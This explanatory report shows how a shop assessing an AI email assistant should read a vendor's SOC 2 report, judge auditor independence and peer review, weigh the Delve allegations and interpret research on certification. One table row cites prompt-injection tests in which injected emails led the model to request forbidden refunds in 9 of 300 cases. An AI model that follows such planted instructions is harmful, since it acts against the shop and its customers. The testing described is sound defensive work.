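| Cover | Type 2; security and confidentiality; 1 January to 30 June 2027 | The period ended four and a half months ago; the assistant was on sale from February |
| Opinion | Clean | The controls in the report worked during those six months |
| System description | "Shared inbox, ticketing and reporting. Add-on products are outside the system." | The price list shows the assistant as an add-on, so the report doesn't cover it |
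| Suppliers | One cloud provider, carved out | The model's host is missing, although it receives every email the assistant reads |
| Failed tests | Two of 25 leavers kept their access for nine days | Relevant to the assistant if either leaver could edit its system prompt |
| Customer duties | Remove leavers' accounts; review access every quarter | Nothing about confirming refunds |

Only the sentence about add-ons clearly excludes the assistant, and a reader without the price list could easily miss it. If the company had omitted that sentence, the missing model host and refund duty would still have been good reasons to ask. A salesperson might honestly answer "yes, we have SOC 2", so the shop should ask which page of the report describes the assistant.

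The failed test is worth following up. Two failures in 25 is 8%, but a sample that small is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 23%. At the end of the report, management says it automated the removal of leavers' access in April. The auditor gave no opinion on that claim, so the shop should check the next report for a better result.

The report is still some evidence about the assistant if the same staff, login system and change process support both products. The shop can ask the company to confirm in writing which of the tested controls apply to the assistant. Hicks and Dettloff point out that adding a service to a report takes little effort when a company manages its controls centrally. If the company says that its controls are the same everywhere, the shop can reasonably ask why it left the assistant out of the report. If the assistant has separate controls, the shop has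 no audit evidence about them.

### What to ask for next

The shop then asks for what the report doesn't contain. Some answers are much more useful than others:

| Request | Useful answer | Answer that needs a follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | "Nine of 300 injected emails led the model to request a forbidden refund. An employee now confirms every refund." | "We test continuously against the latest threats." |
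| Model version policy | "We use a dated version, repeat all tests before changing it and give customers 14 days' notice." | "You always get the newest model." |
| Incident history | "Two drafts contained another shopper's address this year. A shop reported one, and we found the other in our logs." | "We have had no material incidents." |
| Use of data | "The model's host keeps text for 30 days and may not train on it. Here is the clause." | "Your data is secure." |

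A supplier that discloses nine failures has told the shop more than a supplier that gives no figure, and the shop shouldn't penalize it for disclosing them. "No material incidents" could be true, but the supplier decides what counts as material. The shop should also ask how the supplier would find out about a leak. If the supplier relies on complaints, it will miss any leak that the recipient doesn't report.

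The shop can do some of the testing itself in a trial account if the contract allows it. It knows its own return policy better than the supplier, including unusual cases such as a lamp bought in a sale and returned without its box. If 100 varied questions produce no wrong drafts, the error rate for questions of that kind is probably below 3%.

A small shop may not get answers from a supplier because it has little bargaining power. It can still use the assistant for drafts, keep refunds turned off, and refuse to connect an inbox that receives medical questions. A larger customer can ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes and same-day notice of leaks.

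A team building on someone else's model can run its own attack tests, but it can't see how long the host keeps text or when the host plans to retire a model version. It should therefore ask mainly about those two things, and about any other company that handles the text on its way to the model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and the customers who rely on the report have no say in the choice. An auditor who reports many failures may be replaced the next year. Audits of financial statements usually work this way too. Auditors also have reasons to be strict, because they can lose their licence or reputation for careless work. But if customers only check that a report exists, the company has little reason to pay for a careful audit.

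Vendors of compliance-automation software, which collects evidence for an audit, complicate this because some refer their clients to audit firms. The Journal of Accountancy describes vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and build networks of audit firms, often small ones. If such a firm gets 80 of its 100 clients from one vendor, it might lose one client over a strict report, but it could lose all 80 if it annoys the vendor.

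Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor might set the deadline without considering how much evidence the auditor needs, or sell the audit as part of a package at a price the vendor sets. Some contracts forbid the auditor and the vendor from disparaging each other, which could stop the auditor from telling a client about a problem with the vendor's software. In August, the AICPA was still considering how technology companies and private equity affect auditors' independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*).

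The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They have a point, since software that reads settings directly from a company's systems can provide better evidence than screenshots. Several of their critics also work for audit firms that compete with cheap reports. But the AICPA's concern goes beyond price. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, published in Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki describes allegations that vendors promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which CPAs then sign without doing an examination. She says most firms do the work properly but doesn't give a figure for either group.

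### Peer review

In a peer review, another CPA checks a sample of an audit firm's work, normally every three years. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, summarises the new instructions the AICPA gave reviewers in May 2026. Reviewers should find out how the firm uses vendors' platforms, whether it allows reasonable time for each SOC 2 engagement, and whether it adapts the work to each client. If they see signs of trouble, they may select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. They then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or tests.

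Readers can detect copying only by comparing several reports. If half of a large firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two from that template about 81% of the time.

A reviewer who finds that an engagement materially broke professional standards classes it as "nonconforming". The audit firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report and to need follow-up, such as an outside review of finished engagements. The AICPA also has specialists recheck some reviewers' conclusions. This takes time, so a shop that relied on a bad report in 2026 may not hear about the problem for years, if at all.

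Customers can look up an audit firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran, itself an audit firm, also suggests asking for the peer review report and asking whether the auditor has any relationship with a tool provider. A shop with 20 software suppliers can make the reviewers' comparison itself if several of them used the same auditor.

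### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a former Delve client accused Delve, a compliance-automation startup, of producing fake compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyses leaked draft reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494. All 259 Type 2 drafts contained the same test conclusions, including that the client had no security incidents, no significant staff changes and no departing customers in the period. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

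Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company gives clients draft reports to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final versions. It attributes the similar wording to a standard set of controls, which many compliance platforms use. DeepDelver names Accorp as one of two audit firms that handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

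In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik alleges that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, stole data and used it in a smear campaign. Kaushik also admits that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company offered clients free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacts with audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator has dropped Delve from its directory.

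Delve's explanation accounts well for the wording of the controls, because hundreds of small software companies can reasonably adopt the same rule on security software, but it accounts less well for the test results. Each Type 2 draft covered three months. Even if every client had a 99% chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be only about 7%. But the leaked files were drafts, so the final reports could be sound if the results were placeholder text that auditors later replaced with their own findings. DeepDelver argues that the final reports were no different from the drafts.

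A customer can check some of a final report against public facts. For example, if a supplier announced a new head of security in March, a report of no significant staff changes between January and June is wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them, which gives customers a reason to make such checks.

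The dispute also drew attention to LiteLLM, which makes an AI gateway (software that passes an application's requests to models from different suppliers). According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification around the time the company suffered a malware incident. The incident alone doesn't show that the certifications were unsound. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Krrish Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would recertify with Vanta, another compliance-automation vendor, and look for independent auditors. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* has since announced the new SOC 2 report. A team that approved LiteLLM based on the old report should read the new one, first checking who signed it and what period it covers.

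### Whether certified companies are more secure

Even an honest audit might make little difference to security. As with the AI schemes, companies choose whether to seek certification, and their reasons can make it look more or less effective than it is when certified companies are compared with uncertified ones.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, from around 2010, describes the best-known case of certified businesses being less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Edelman used an independent service's safety ratings to compare websites with and without a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little checking, so a dubious site could get the seal easily, and it had more to gain from looking respectable than a well-known shop did. The result doesn't mean that the seal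 made any site worse.

The result may not apply to ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, because a proper audit takes months of work and a careless company may give up or fail. Selection would then have the opposite effect and make certified companies look safer. An audit that a company can pass by accepting pre-filled forms, as DeepDelver describes, would be more like the TRUSTe seal.

Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't measure breaches in a way that shows whether certification reduces them. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 certified German companies about their motives, the effects they noticed and the obstacles they met. The survey can't show whether certification reduced breaches because it included no uncertified companies. It helps explain who seeks certification, since companies in information and communication technology adopt the standard more often than others. Comparing certified with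 uncertified companies would therefore partly compare industries. Technology companies may attract more attacks, which would make certification look less effective than it is, or employ more security staff, which would make it look more effective.

*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and finds that share prices rose by more than the market would explain. Investors may have expected fewer breaches or, just as plausibly, new contracts from customers who insist on a certificate. The sample includes only companies that publicised their certification.

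Other work checks whether breached companies were certified, as in PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. PECB offers ISO/IEC 27001 training and certification, so it has an interest in the result, but the bigger problem is that few companies were certified. PECB's own figures imply about 24,000 worldwide in 2014. Suppose 5% of the companies big enough for such a breach were certified, and the list contained 20 breaches. Even if certification had no effect, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 20 breached companies was certified.

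A thesis by Aayush Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most important areas for prevention. But every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the comparison doesn't measure how often certified organisations avoid one. Selecting major breaches also over-represents large organisations, which may be more likely to hold certificates, and this would make certification look less effective than it is.

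A stronger study would need a case where some companies had to get certified regardless of how careful they were. For example, if a government required certification for suppliers above a certain size, researchers could compare breaches at companies just above and just below the limit, before and after the rule. They would have to look equally hard for breaches in both groups, because companies with good monitoring discover breaches that others miss.
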